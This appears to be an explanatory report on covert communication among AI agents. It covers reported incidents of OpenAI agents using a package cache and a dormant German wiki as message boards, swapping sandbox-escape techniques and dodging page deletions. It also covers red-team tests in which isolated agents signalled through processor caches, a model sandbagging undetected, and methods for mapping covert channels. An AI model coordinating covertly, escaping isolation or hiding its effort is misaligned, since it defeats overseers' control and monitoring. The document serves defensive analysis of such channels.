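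Nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and METR expects that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had used the board. METR noticed no case of the model lying about what it had read, but was not confident of being able to detect one.

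### The German wiki

The second case became public on 4 September 2026, when Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

Each agent had an ordinary research task, which was to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. It had perhaps 15 minutes for the first question, followed by a long break, and then much less time for each later question, 65 seconds in one example. An agent that already knew the questions or had the answers ready would have had a large advantage. The researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

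Agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May, when they posted lists of useful links that may have been only notes for their own use. On 16 June, activity jumped and agents began to address each other directly, asking for answers, pooling results and exchanging ways around their sandbox restrictions. On 20 June, one agent posted a technique for getting past network limits, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names on the posts. This isn't a count of agents, because they chose their own names and could change them.

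The wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages by 19 June. One agent noticed that the deletions were going in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that this is where the "zz" on the Artifactory board came from, but the evidence for that link is weaker than the similar names suggest. METR believes that agents used "zz" on Artifactory because the usual tool for reading the cache listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put their messages at the top. METR also mentions that the agent that started the board had seen a repository called "zzhacked". The researchers who found the wiki posts think a separate group of agents wrote them, and OpenAI also calls the two incidents unrelated.

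### Why "read-only" access was not read-only

The agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. Browsers normally send one type of request to fetch a page and another to submit a change, so a sandbox can allow only the first type in order to make access read-only. But websites don't have to follow this convention. Some old sites, including DSE wiki, accept edits through the type of request meant for reading, so the agents could write to the wiki with only read access.

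To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address that it chooses. If the site publishes a record of the addresses requested, a request to read a page also leaves text where others can find it. Fortune (2026) reported an example at Vanderbilt University, where a public statistics page showed tens of thousands of requests for one news address. The requests left the agents' queries about crime data, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could see.

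The earlier of the two July boards on Artifactory worked the same way. Agents requested discussion pages with made-up names, and the cache stored the names. So an overseer cannot tell from the agent's permissions alone whether access is read-only. They also have to find out what the server stores and who can see it.

In Kemmerer's terms, a note on a wiki page is an overt channel. A website's list of requested addresses is closer to a covert one, because the list is a by-product of running the site. The agents wrote readable words in both.

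### Were they OpenAI's agents?

The researchers could see only what the agents had posted and what the site had recorded about its visitors, so their attribution was circumstantial. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, citing Reuters, reported that about half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone can choose such a name. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies.

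The wiki's visitor records were more telling. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in them on 21 June. The agents, which had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only briefly on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. collusion.wiki concludes that OpenAI had probably discovered the board and intervened. The timing supports this, because curiosity could explain why somebody at OpenAI looked at the wiki but not why the agents stopped a day later.

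OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not comment meaningfully on findings it had not seen. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the wiki activity would not have belonged in a report on Hugging Face. On 5 September, the day after publication, it confirmed the main point in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, which referred to the "wiki incident," in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

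OpenAI's confirmation establishes in general whose agents they were, but not where every post came from or when the company found out. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting such incidents. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI excluded the wiki from what METR and Redwood could investigate. A report on Hugging Face could reasonably omit the wiki if the two groups of agents were separate, but that would not explain why the public heard about the episode from outsiders more than two months after the agents had stopped.

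As on Artifactory, a message monitor would have missed the posts. Anyone who checked the addresses in the agents' web requests for text would probably have found them. The first person known to have reacted was the wiki's administrator, within 26 days of the first post. If the researchers are right about the visits on 21 June, OpenAI took about four weeks to react. The researchers found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents, and the public learned of them 103 days after the first one.

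They could reconstruct the exchange because the wiki keeps a history of edits longer than 64 characters, including edits to pages that the administrator had deleted. Shorter edits could be permanently lost. They also had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they know much less than METR about why the agents acted this way.

People found more sites within days. Fortune described nearly 30 edits by agents on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that volunteers were still finding more sites. The count of 18,000 posts therefore covers only what people had found by early September, and the agents probably wrote more.

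### How unusual were the conditions?

The July board grew under conditions that most companies would not reproduce. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an OpenAI research model trained to be highly persistent. Many also had tasks they could not complete. No model had ever solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part.

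The other evidence shows that agents communicate even without such extreme conditions. The agent that left the first note in May wanted a missing file, and the agents on the wiki were looking up public statistics. Like the July agents, they faced an obstacle, such as a blocked download or a very short deadline, and had a place where other agents might help. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

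In a test by OpenAI, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99 per cent. But the test measured attacks, so it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would leave each other notes, which matters more for the two code reviewers.

Both cases may also give a misleading picture of how agents communicate, because messages in plain words are the easiest kind to find. METR made some effort to check for other kinds. Besides the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", the same part of the cache contained about 18.8 million others. The investigators examined these with an OpenAI researcher's help and concluded that they did not look like intentional communication. Most seemed to be left over from attempts to cheat on the tests. This check could find entries that looked like messages, but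 it would be much less likely to catch a signal in the timing or order of the requests.

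## Can agents communicate when messages, shared files and the network are removed?

Agents can communicate without messages, shared files or a network if their sandboxes run on the same hardware and somebody asks them to. OpenAI showed this in tests it made public on 23 October 2026. It put agents in separate microVMs on shared machines, removed the network and any shared files they could write to, and asked them to exchange secrets. The agents did so using the processor. In most of the tests, OpenAI told the agents which channel to use or how to use it, so the result is narrower than some press coverage suggested.

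### OpenAI's isolation tests

By September, OpenAI was training its most capable models without access to the live internet. The models instead searched and browsed an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages. On 20 September, one model got out of this environment through a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training and had teams of agents look for other weaknesses in its research systems (red-teaming). It resumed training on 1 October, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the work three weeks later.

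Tom's Hardware reported that the agents' goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents from which OpenAI had isolated them. They ran on some of the company's most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model. The whole exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, though communication was only one part of it.

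OpenAI ran the tests on purpose-built copies of its research infrastructure. It gave the agents the infrastructure's source code, configuration details and documentation of potential vulnerabilities. This makes sense for a defender, because if agents with this information fail, agents with less will probably fail too. The agents' successes are harder to interpret, since an agent doing ordinary work would not have the same documents.

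In the communication tests, the agents had to exchange synthetic secrets, which are invented data with no use outside the test. This made the result easy to check, because an agent can't work out an arbitrary secret from its task. If it reports the right one, the information must have reached it from somewhere. Matching verdicts from two code reviewers would be much weaker evidence of communication, because both reviewers read the same code.

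Tom's Hardware describes four channels, each of which used a different shared resource:

- **Processor cache.** This is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor has used recently. One agent changed what the cache held, and the other detected the change by timing its own reads.
- **Storage.** One agent varied how heavily it used the shared storage, and the other measured the effect on speed.
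- **Processor time.** Agents in a shared container, a type of sandbox whose programs use one operating-system kernel, competed for time on the processor.
- **Certificate cache.** The offline world stored TLS certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity.

The agents' clearest success was with the processor cache. Once they had agreed on a protocol for encoding and decoding signals, they passed synthetic secrets without changing a shared file or opening a network connection. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit, according to Tom's Hardware.

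The channels through storage, processor time and the processor cache are versions of Lampson's example of system load. The certificate cache is more like the reviewers' package cache, because a software service maintains it. Giving each agent its own physical machine would separate their processors, but agents that used the same copy of the offline world could still share its certificate cache.

The certificate cache also resembles Artifactory, the package repository that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. OpenAI provided both the repository and the offline world so that agents could work without the public internet, and each substitute gave isolated agents something new to share. An overseer who cuts off a network should therefore examine its replacement as carefully as the network itself.

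### Why separate virtual machines still share hardware

A virtual machine is a computer that software creates inside a physical one. The software that manages it, called a hypervisor, gives each virtual machine its own portion of memory and stops programs in one from reading or changing data in another. But all the virtual machines on a physical computer run on the same processors. Sharing processors saves money, particularly for AI agents, because an agent's virtual machine may be idle while the model generates its next action, and other virtual machines can use the processor in the meantime.

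A processor can fetch data from its cache much faster than from main memory. Processor cores commonly share part of the cache, which is too small to hold everything that every program needs. Program A in one virtual machine can therefore push the data of program B, in another, out of the cache by loading its own. The hypervisor prevents A from reading B's data, but it doesn't prevent B from detecting that its own data has become slower to load, so the delay can carry a signal from A to B.

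The agents can communicate without breaking any rule that the hypervisor enforces. Each reads its own memory and measures its own speed, so an overseer who checked both sandboxes' permissions would find nothing wrong. Ryan Orhan, a technology commentator quoted by Tom's Hardware, similarly writes that the isolation "wasn't necessarily broken at the software level".

In another part of the exercise, OpenAI's agents escaped from microVMs by combining several software flaws, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. An escape gives an agent access to the host machine, and developers can usually prevent a repeat by fixing the flaws. Communication through the cache, by contrast, gives neither agent access to anything new, and there may be no faulty code to fix because the cache is working as designed.

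Spectre and Meltdown, two processor attacks made public in 2018, used the same timing technique. In those attacks, a hostile program extracted data that the victim leaked unintentionally. OpenAI's two agents cooperated, so they had a covert channel, although the company's statement calls what they found "hardware side-channels".

Agents may also share the hardware that runs their models. In November 2026, two researchers showed that models on the same inference server can influence each other's computation, though they call their setup "quite contrived", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors*.

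### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual-machine projects. It also added checks to its monitoring systems to spot models trying to collaborate, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported. According to TechCentral.ie, the company contributed security patches to the Linux kernel, Docker's Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers, which are all open source. Other companies that build sandboxes from the same software can benefit from these repairs too.

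The patches appear to deal mainly with the escapes. For the processor cache, Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* reports that OpenAI updated its monitoring to recognise this form of communication. This may let OpenAI stop agents that use the channel, but two sandboxes on the same host still share a cache.

Such a monitor could examine either the host's hardware or the agents' conduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a general approach based on conduct, in which monitors look for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. This approach seems promising for a hardware channel, because an agent has to write or run a program to use one. A program that repeatedly measures how long memory takes to load would be an odd thing for a code reviewer to write, and its text would normally appear in the tool-call log, which the message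 monitor does not cover.

According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI also claims that its monitoring currently catches all attempts to bypass security, though it expects that future models may discover unknown weaknesses. The claim is easier to support for a red-team exercise than for ordinary training, because in an exercise the company has ordered the attempts and can check whether the monitor caught each one. In ordinary training, it can count only the attempts it knows about, so it might never count one that the monitor missed.

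Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks without making this apparent, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. Holding back effort is different from trying to bypass security, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a monitor will detect everything a model does against its developer's wishes.

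Besides patching software and extending its monitoring, OpenAI now allows agents to communicate only with other agents it has authorised, and the offline world includes a message board where agents can collaborate. An official board may reduce the need for an improvised one, and an overseer can read it. It does not help with agents that should work independently, such as the two reviewers.

OpenAI has also made large-scale red-teaming part of its safety cases for training and evaluating frontier models, which are structured arguments that these activities are safe enough to proceed. On 18 November, the company said that it continuously tests whether teams of its strongest models can communicate with agents from which they should be isolated. Regular testing is important because a change to the infrastructure can introduce a new shared resource, and a more capable model may be able to use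 one that an earlier model couldn't.

### A known channel and a new kind of engineer

A 2017 paper at the NDSS security conference demonstrated a covert cache channel between virtual machines on Amazon EC2, a service that rents out computing power. Tom's Hardware notes that the channel was fast enough to carry an SSH connection, a standard way to log in to and control a remote computer.

SSH ends the connection if it detects that data has been altered, so a channel that garbled even a small part of the traffic would be of little use. The researchers must therefore have had a reliable way to handle errors, and they achieved this on a commercial cloud service. Their result suggests that cache channels can be clear and reliable enough to matter.

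OpenAI's agents used a type of channel that was already well established. In 2017, people with specialist knowledge had to design a code, cope with interference and write the programs for both ends. Tom's Hardware reports that AI agents can now build such a channel themselves when asked, including the encoding. OpenAI supplied the protocol in some of its tests, so the agents probably did less of the design in those.

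A cache channel was unlikely to appear in ordinary software unless a specialist had deliberately put it there, and a company could inspect the software before installing it. But an agent writes new programs as it works, and inspecting its software at the start would not reveal programs it writes later. The overseer therefore also has to examine what the agent runs.

An attacker may also use prompt injection to make an agent communicate. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Tom's Hardware suggests that a hijacked agent could send data through the cache to an ordinary program on the same machine, rather than to another agent. A monitor that checked only network traffic would not detect the data leaving the sandbox.

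An attacker would have to get the receiving program onto the same physical host as the hijacked agent, but a cloud provider normally decides where each customer's virtual machines run. The program would also have to be ready when the agent started sending. OpenAI arranged the shared hosts for its tests, so its agents did not have to find a way onto the same host.

### Ability, discovery and inclination

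Coverage of the October tests often merged three claims that require different evidence:

- **Ability when instructed:** agents can use a known channel when somebody points them to it.
- **Discovery:** agents can find a channel without help.
- **Inclination:** agents would use a channel even though nobody had asked them to.

The tests are good evidence that agents can communicate across a boundary meant to prevent it. OpenAI asked the agents to exchange secrets, and they did. One successful exchange is enough to show that the boundary failed, whatever help the agents received. This is the most useful finding for a company deciding whether separate microVMs are enough to isolate two agents.

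Evidence that the agents discovered the channels by themselves is much weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that in most of the tests OpenAI either pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol. OpenAI's statement that the agents "did find" hardware channels, and Engadget's similar report that they found a way to communicate, could easily give the impression that the agents worked everything out alone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* goes further and claims that they found the technique "on their own".

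The word "most" allows for tests in which the agents had neither kind of help, and they may have discovered a channel in one of those. Even then, they knew from their goal that a channel might exist, and they had the source code and the documents on possible weaknesses. A better test of discovery would give agents the same goal in an ordinary sandbox, without the documents or any hint about which resource to try. The testers could then report how often the agents succeeded and how long they took.

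Failing such a test also wouldn't establish that a model lacks the ability to find a channel, because it might have held back, as GPT-6 Astra did on red-team tasks. There is no direct evidence that the agents in the October tests held back, since Kovacs' report concerns GPT-6 Astra and the models named in those tests were GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal model. The possibility matters much less for successes, because an agent that delivered the right secret must have found some way to do it.

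The October tests provide no evidence that agents are inclined to communicate, because the agents were instructed to do so. To study inclination, testers would have to give agents a task on which communication would help, either not mention communication or forbid it, and see whether the agents communicated anyway. The Artifactory case comes much closer to this, since those agents communicated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

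OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the term "side channels" for the channels that agents improvised in training, but its representative example is readable text in web addresses on a shared page. The similar name makes it easy to confuse these with the separate evidence on "hardware side-channels" from October. Agents have left each other readable notes without being asked, and they have signalled through a processor when asked, but neither finding establishes that they would signal through a processor without being asked.

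Agents may use hardware channels less readily than written notes because hardware channels take more work. An agent can leave a note in seconds, but a signal through the processor cache requires both agents to be active on the same host and at least one of them to write a program that measures the effect. An agent that only wants a missing file would probably try something simpler first. If an overseer has blocked all the simpler options, however, the difficulty of using hardware channels is no longer very reassuring.

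The other agent must also be paying attention. The agents on Artifactory came across readable traces of each other, but an agent that notices its data loading slowly has no obvious reason to think another agent is responsible. OpenAI's agents could interpret the signals because they had agreed on a protocol first.

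## How can the receiving agent know what a signal means?

Suppose reviewer B sees that reviewer A has put three jobs in the test queue. The carrier has worked, because B has observed something that A changed. But B needs a convention to know whether three jobs mean "approve", "reject" or nothing. Two agents can agree on a convention beforehand, learn one by working together repeatedly, or settle on a meaning that seems obvious to both. They may also have the same expectations because they had the same training.

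Some signals need no convention because the receiver can infer their meaning from the task. When B found the encryption-testing library in the package cache, it could guess what A had been examining. A could also install the library deliberately, knowing what B would conclude. But signals like this can express only a limited range of subjects. Installing a library can show B which part of the code worries A, but B would need a convention to read it as "I have decided to reject this change".

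### Agreeing on a code beforehand

Agents can most reliably establish what a signal means by agreeing on it in advance, and much of the older literature assumes that they have done so. Prior agreement also allowed OpenAI's agents to read each other's signals through the processor cache.

In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much a fixed code helps players who can't send messages. In one of their games, each of three computer players had a digit that only the other two could see. A player could use its turn to guess its own digit or to give a hint, which revealed whether one segment of another player's digit was lit, as on a calculator display. The choice of hint could also carry a second message. The researchers gave all the players the same table linking hints to messages and trained them to use it. Their games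 took about 8.6 steps on average, compared with 12.4 for players without a table.

The researchers filled in the table at random, which shows that a code doesn't have to resemble what it stands for. An outsider who asked what each hint would naturally mean would learn nothing about the second message, and neither would a receiver without the table. Wang and colleagues point out that the choice of action transmits no information to a player that can't tell what the sender intended by it.

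People also teach each other codes. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and try to play them in the right order. They can't discuss the cards, but a player may use a turn to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. An online community publishes and teaches conventions for these hints. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, analysed 425 games from the site where that community plays. For each card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than predicted.

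Conventions may not account for all of that difference, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also reduce failures. That tendency is a weaker explanation for the community's "finesse" convention, in which a player hints at one card to tell the partner to play a different card that has received no hints. In 193 plays that fitted this pattern, the literal information implied a 70 per cent chance of failure, but only 6 per cent failed.

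A code agreed in advance must reach both agents somehow, which gives an overseer a chance to find it. If it arrives in an instruction, a permitted message or a shared file, the overseer can look for that text, though it may be stored somewhere other than the signals and date from weeks before the first one. If the agents acquired the code in training, there may be no such text.

### Learning a code by working together

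Partners can also develop a convention that nobody gave them. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. An early example is a bridge experiment in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2018). Bridge partners bid for a contract, a commitment to win a certain number of rounds, without seeing each other's cards. In the experiment the opposing pair always passed, so the two partners could inform each other only through their own bids.

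Each player used one neural network to estimate the partner's hand from the bidding so far, and another to choose the next bid based on that estimate and the player's own cards. The researchers rewarded the players for reaching a good contract, and added a bonus when a bid brought the partner's estimate closer to the bidder's actual hand. They alternated between training the two networks so that the players learned to make and interpret bids together.

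The players were tested on 30,000 deals, and the results were averaged over six training runs. A player that ignored its partner learned faster at first, but the communicating players overtook it after about 400 rounds of training. Players with no bonus for informative bids learned more slowly in the later stages. By then, the bids had acquired definite meanings. Players opened at the lowest level in spades if they had at least 4.5 points' worth of high cards in that suit and less in every other suit. In one recorded deal, a player passed and its partner lowered its estimate of that player's high cards in every suit, so passing also conveyed information. When the partner then bid clubs, the player who had passed raised its estimate of the partner's clubs.

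Players that could remember only the latest bid did worse, probably because the order of bids carries information too. The reviewers face a similar limit if B can see only the test queue's current length.

The bridge players shared the same networks, much as two copies of a model do, but they also had help that deployed agents do not get, because each player's reward during training depended on what its partner had inferred. Reviewer A, by contrast, can't check what B inferred from the queue. In a separate test, Tian and colleagues gave two players different estimating networks, and one still learned to guide the other to a goal that only the guide could see. They left open how well such players would cope with partners that reason differently.

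The Hanabi research of 2026 shows a convention developing in stages. Fukushima and Puphal examined five levels of computer player as well as the human games. In training, the first level learned to take hints literally, and each later level learned to interpret the play of the level before it. Players' margin over the literal prediction rose from 1.6 percentage points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. Three quarters of the fifth level's margin came from cards played immediately after a colour hint. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's rank, so by the literal reading 41 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8 per cent did. The players had come to treat a colour hint as a sign that the card was ready to play.

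AI agents can learn in a similar way while they work, with no further training. Dineen and colleagues found that some pairings of frontier models learned over repeated interaction to convey a confidential finding, although their instructions forbade it.

The carrier in that study was the text of ordinary task messages. Text is an unusually good carrier because it arrives intact and in order, and the receiver knows who sent it. The agents also found out after every round whether the receiver had been right. The result should extend most readily to carriers with the same advantages, such as file names or visible choices between tools. It is much weaker evidence about queue delays or processor load, where the receiver would have to learn the code from observations that are often wrong.

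Feedback may be scarcer, because normally nobody tells B whether it has guessed A's verdict correctly. But if the company keeps both reviewers informed by showing them the final decisions after each change, it unintentionally gives them roughly this kind of feedback.

### Why separately trained partners misunderstand each other

A learned convention is often arbitrary. Suppose one pair of Hanabi players learns that a colour hint means "play this card", and another pair learns that it means "keep this card". Both pairs may score well, but a player from the first pair would ruin games with a partner from the second.

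Researchers call a game with a training partner self-play and a game with a stranger cross-play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed testing players both with themselves and with unfamiliar partners. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), standard training methods still typically produce conventions that work within the training population but fail outside it. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes getting every player to adopt the same conventions, even within one population, as a significant hurdle.

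Some training methods aim to help agents work with partners they didn't train with. Other-Play, for example, discourages players from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Wolski and colleagues tested whether it still works when developers write the training code differently. They trained players with 22 versions of the code, eight times each, and discarded the 11 versions whose players were weak even with their own partners. The remaining players scored about the same with partners from another run of the same version (4.89 on average) as with partners from a different version (4.85).

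Developers who follow the same method may therefore produce compatible players without sharing code. But the study covers only one game and one method, and the method is designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The study gives no reason to expect players that learned their conventions in ordinary training to be compatible.

The company could apply this by choosing two reviewers built by different developers. A and B would then be less likely to share a convention picked up in training. They would still share meanings learned from human writing, which may be enough for a simple signal.

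### Choosing what seems obvious

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without talking. Two strangers who must meet in a city may both go to the same well-known place, because each considers what the other would find obvious. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people. Each question had three versions, which asked the player to pick an option, to guess what a partner would pick, or to choose the same option as the partner. The researchers shuffled the options so that two players could not match just by choosing the first one listed.

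Models often coordinated as well as people or better, but they didn't always choose the same answers as people. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess a partner's choice tended to choose 2000, the start of a new millennium. Models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. An overseer who relies on their own sense of what is obvious could miss a signal that two models would interpret the same way.

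noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a company's commentary on the German wiki, interprets the agents' choice of that site as a focal point. Thousands of agents with no shared memory ended up on one almost abandoned wiki, supposedly because models with the same training make the same move when they face the same problem. There is a less striking explanation for at least part of this. Few websites accept edits through requests meant for reading, so the agents had few places to choose from, and once some had posted there, others could find the posts. The focal-point explanation fits the first arrivals better than the thousands who came later.

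Even a perfect focal point only leads two parties to choose the same place or option. If A and B both choose 1979, neither has learned anything about the other's review. To convey a verdict, A needs at least two possible signals, and B must match each one to the right verdict. B can sometimes guess the match from the carrier, since a reviewer who runs many tests probably has doubts, and one who runs few probably doesn't. Schroeder de Witt compares such shared expectations to a codebook that the parties already have. Aharon and colleagues tested agreement on a single option, which is easier than reading a signal.

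### The advantage of identical copies

Copies of one model can use their own interpretation of a signal to predict each other's, without having to work out what a stranger would find obvious. Before creating a long queue, A can consider how it would interpret one, and B can interpret the queue by considering what it would have meant by it. In the focal-point tests, models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

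The agreement seems to come from shared habits more than from thinking about the partner. One question offered five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, calculated from the published scores. That chance would be 20 per cent if everyone chose at random.

| Instruction | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
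| Pick an option | 29% | 56% |
| Choose the same option as your partner | 87% | 54% |

People agreed far more often when they were trying to, while the models agreed about as often either way. The averages over the 14 questions first used in Amsterdam show a similar contrast. On a scale where random choice scores 1, people's average rose from 1.12 to 1.85 when they had to coordinate, but the average for Meta's Llama models rose only from 2.02 to 2.24. Giving models more time to reason didn't help. One model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the shuffled list.

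Two copies of a model can share a convention without either having tried to create one, so telling them not to devise a code might not remove it. Their shared habits also make them behave alike when no information passes between them.

On the Artifactory board, similar training probably helped agents understand abbreviated English that puzzled the investigators. But filling in missing context is easier than giving a meaning to a delay or a number.

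Copies such as A and B also have different prompts and histories, and a model's output normally includes some random variation. A fresh copy would not know a convention that two agents developed while working together. An overseer could therefore ask another copy what a signal suggests to it and learn something about inherited expectations, but little about a code that A and B had developed on their own. Schroeder de Witt argues more generally that outsiders who can't rerun the learning process usually can't predict the conventions it produces.

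Training can connect these two cases. If agents improvise a signal during training and it raises their score, later copies may all inherit it. OpenAI has seen training reinforce improvised channels in rare cases, but the published evidence doesn't show that the model behind the July board learned a particular code this way.

### Are these channels impractical without a pre-arranged code?

One objection, which holds for some carriers, is that agents may get little use from a shared queue or processor. Two agents with no agreed code must discover one through a noisy, slow carrier, at moments when both happen to be monitoring it.

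Noise makes a code slower to learn. Suppose A's signal has two forms, B reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and B finds out after each review what A had decided. After five reviews, B has a 94 per cent chance of correctly identifying which form means "reject". If other users disturb the queue so much that B's accuracy in reading the signal falls to 55 per cent, B needs about 250 reviews to have the same chance.

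Identical copies might skip those 250 reviews because they already expect a signal to mean the same thing. Even then, the signal would be noisy. With only 55 correct readings in 100, A would have to repeat it about 250 times to convey one verdict with 94 per cent confidence. A program can quickly vary the load on a processor that many times, but repeating the signal in the test queue would take hundreds of pointless jobs, which anyone reading the tool-call log should notice.

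A receiver can often still interpret a signal after a delay, provided that the signal lasts. Fukushima and Puphal blocked their fifth-level Hanabi players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. Many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later, which shows that the hint had kept its meaning, although the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1 out of 25. Forbidding the play for as long as the player knew only the card's colour lowered the score by 5.8 points. The card stays in the player's hand during the wait, just as a package stays in a cache, but a brief load on a processor disappears before a late receiver can interpret it.

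The players also had substitutes for most of their conventions. Blocking the eight largest one at a time lowered the score by a combined 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84. If an overseer blocks one carrier, agents may therefore switch to another. The Hanabi players, however, had learned all their conventions beforehand and did not invent new ones in response.

Being identical copies helps two agents least with synchronisation. The receiving agent must know which observations belong to the signal and where it starts. A pattern of load on a busy host doesn't mark its own beginning and end, unlike a note in a file. Two agents that think alike won't necessarily act at the same moment, and even if they use programs to keep time, they still need to know when to start.

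Taken together, these problems affect the carriers very differently:

| Carrier | Where B could get the meaning without a code | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, descriptive file names, memory stores | Ordinary language | No |
| Package cache, named test runs, visible choice of tools | The task, or learning with feedback | No for hints about the task, partly for an arbitrary message |
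| Queue length, run numbers, rate limits | An obvious reading, such as many tests meaning doubt | Largely on a busy service, much less on a private one |
| Short pauses, processor load, delays on the model's server | Very little | Yes, in ordinary use |

The entries in the table are judgements, because no published experiment has compared these carriers using agents that had no shared code. The last row also assumes that nobody gives the agents one. That assumption matters, because agents that had a shared code in OpenAI's October tests passed secrets through a processor cache. Agents might get the code from any file, message or instruction that both can read, so an overseer worried about hardware channels may find it easier to search for the code than for the signal.

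## How can an analyst find the channels in a system before they are used?

An analyst can find many covert channels by listing what two parties share, then checking which operations change each item and which reveal it. The two main methods from computer security are to fill in a table called a shared resource matrix from a description of the system, and to try to prove that the system has a mathematical property called noninterference. Both methods apply to the system rather than the programs running on it, so they can still help when those programs are AI agents whose behaviour nobody can fully specify.

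### The shared resource matrix

Before 1983, analysts mostly looked for storage and timing channels case by case, with little assurance that they had found them all. Kemmerer gave them a procedure:

1. List the shared resources and break each one into attributes. Two programs may see different attributes of the same file, such as its size and whether somebody has locked it. Each attribute becomes a row.
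2. List the operations that programs can request from the system. Each operation becomes a column.
3. Read the description of each operation. Write R where it refers to an attribute and M where it modifies one. In a plain English description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually point to an R, and "set" and "change" to an M.
4. Add indirect references. Suppose logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and another operation reads that list. That operation never touches the password file, but the list might reveal something about it, so the operation also gets an R in the password row. Repeat this until no new marks appear.
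5. Discard every row that lacks either an R or an M, and judge the remaining references one at a time.

In Kemmerer's method, the analyst classifies each reference in one of four ways. The two parties may already have a legal channel for the same information, the reference may reveal nothing useful, or the sender and receiver may be the same program. Any other reference is a potential channel, and the analyst looks for a realistic way to use it.

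He tried the method on a toy system with eight file operations. Of the 28 entries he judged, only four were potential channels. One arose because the system would not let a program lock a file for writing while another program had it open. A program with read-only permission could therefore pass on information by opening the file, which made another program's attempt to lock it fail.

### A matrix for the two reviewers

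Suppose the company gives reviewers A and B five operations:

- **Install library** fetches a library from the package cache. If the library isn't there, the cache downloads it and keeps a copy. The reply states whether the library was already in the cache.
- **Run tests** adds a job to the shared queue and returns the result when the job has finished.
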